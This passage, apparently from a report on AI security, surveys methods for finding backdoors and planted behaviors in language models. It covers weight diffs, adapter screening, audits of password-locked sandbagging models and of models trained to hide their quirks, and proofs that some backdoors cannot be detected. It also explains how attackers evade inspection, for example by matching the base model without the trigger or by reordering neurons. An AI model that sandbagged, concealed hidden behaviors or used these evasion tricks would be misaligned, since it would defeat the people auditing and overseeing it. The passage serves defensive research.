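The inspector should look for outliers as well as measure how much the model has changed overall. Suppose that fine-tuning changes each of 12,000 neurons in a layer by 1 percent, while an edit changes seven of them by 100 percent. If all the neurons started out the same size, the total change from the edit would be only about 2.4 times as large as that from fine-tuning ($\sqrt{7}$ compared with $\sqrt{1.2}$), but the largest change in any single neuron would be 100 times as large. Fine-tuning the edited model afterward wouldn't hide the outliers unless it changed those neurons substantially.

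Looking for outliers doesn't work for a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning. The inspector has to work out what many small weight changes do together. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's and find the directions in which the difference has the strongest effect. They then translate those directions into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

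Petrowitsch and colleagues' best method put a word related to the backdoor among the first ten words in 11 of 12 settings, all using a model with four billion weights. But the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real inspector would have to notice it among many lists of unrelated words. They therefore describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Another of their methods, which searches for the trigger, ranked the trigger words just as high in the controls as in the models with hidden behavior. A high ranking therefore showed that fine-tuning had taught a model to recognize those words, but not that they caused it to do anything bad.

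An attacker who expects a particular comparison can avoid it. Some methods compare a model's outputs or internal calculations with those of its base on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues defeated these methods by training the backdoored model to match its base whenever the trigger was absent. Comparing weights still worked, but an attacker can reorder the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections, which makes the weights look different almost everywhere without changing the model's behavior. None of the methods withstood both tricks, so an inspector would need to combine them. Large differences throughout a supposedly light fine-tune would also be a warning sign.

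Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean, which doesn't have to be the suspect's exact base. They train the public model to imitate the suspect's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for new prompts on which the two still differ. One of their backdoors was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered it stood out by 204 standard deviations on one measure, and near misses by only 3.7. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger would mostly have near misses to work with, so this method can suggest topics to investigate but needs a large and varied set of prompts.

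### Screening adapters

An adapter is a list of differences from its base model, so an inspector can examine it without first subtracting the base model's weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a method that does this without running the model. The method measures whether an adapter concentrates its effect in a few directions or spreads it over many, and flags adapters that depart from the normal pattern. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a three-billion-weight Llama model, it was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for calling every adapter clean. Its false-alarm rate was below 2 percent.

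These results may not carry over to other models. In Lelle's experiments, a similar statistic worked perfectly on a small model but did little better than guessing on a larger one. If one adapter in 10,000 were poisoned, even a 2 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 200 false flags for every correct one.

Security companies have also begun to develop such screening. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before a company deploys them. The second stage improves accuracy only if it doesn't make the same errors as the first. The paper is a vendor's account of its own method, so buyers should want to see the method tested on adapters that CrowdStrike didn't choose.

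### Audits for planted behavior

Researchers also test inspectors by planting a behavior in a model and asking someone else to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether one team could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test, in models prepared by another. The first team prepared five models, two of which deliberately scored badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal calculations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers. The first team had given the models harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, which made the honest ones look suspicious.

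The inspectors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A company that only wants the model to perform properly could use this training anyway. It would be less useful against a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the company couldn't train the model on the correct response to it.

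In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with an AI agent as the inspector. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and trained the models not to admit them. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
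|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internal calculations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that examined the models' internal calculations helped less than having many varied prompts. They were somewhat useful with the easier models, but the agent often ignored them or couldn't tell useful evidence from noise. Having the model's files could still help indirectly, because the three best tools require control over the exact text the model receives, which a chat window doesn't give.

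Success also depended on how the model had learned its behavior. The best tool succeeded in up to 87 percent of audits when the model had learned from documents describing the behavior. It helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if that model had also gone through the stronger training against confessing. Backdoors are probably even harder to find, because they need a trigger, while several of the planted behaviors appeared in ordinary answers without one.

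The inspectors in both experiments worked without the training data. In Lamerton and Roger's work on secret loyalties, reading the data exposed poisoned conversations that questioning the model had mostly missed. These experiments suggest that an auditor should ask for the training data as well as the weights.

### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Inspection may never catch every hidden behavior, even as it improves. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key and can use it to get any application approved with tiny changes, such as altering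 the last digits of the amount.

Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde{h}$ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient inspection program $D$, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. No practical program could then tell the two classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing.

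Goldwasser and colleagues describe two kinds of backdoor. The first works on any classifier and assumes only that nobody can forge digital signatures. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An inspector who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. But someone who examined the weights might notice the added signature check.

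The stronger construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with those random numbers. The proof covers two simple types of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. It relies on the assumption that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices.

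The theorem shows that no general inspection method is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. An attacker could in principle add a signature check to a language model, because it outputs one of many possible tokens much as a classifier outputs one of several categories. But the stronger proof doesn't cover the large language models people download, which have many layers, all adjusted during long training. The theorem also doesn't rule out detecting ordinary backdoors, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones in its tests.

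*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what attackers can do through poisoned data alone. Suppose the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels, meaning which examples get the bad answer. If a given number of labeled examples is enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with that many examples can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

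The defender still has to get those labeled examples, which usually means someone has already discovered the backdoor in use. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret rule directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training. An exact rerun wouldn't expose tampered random numbers either, because it would use the same ones. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer used them.
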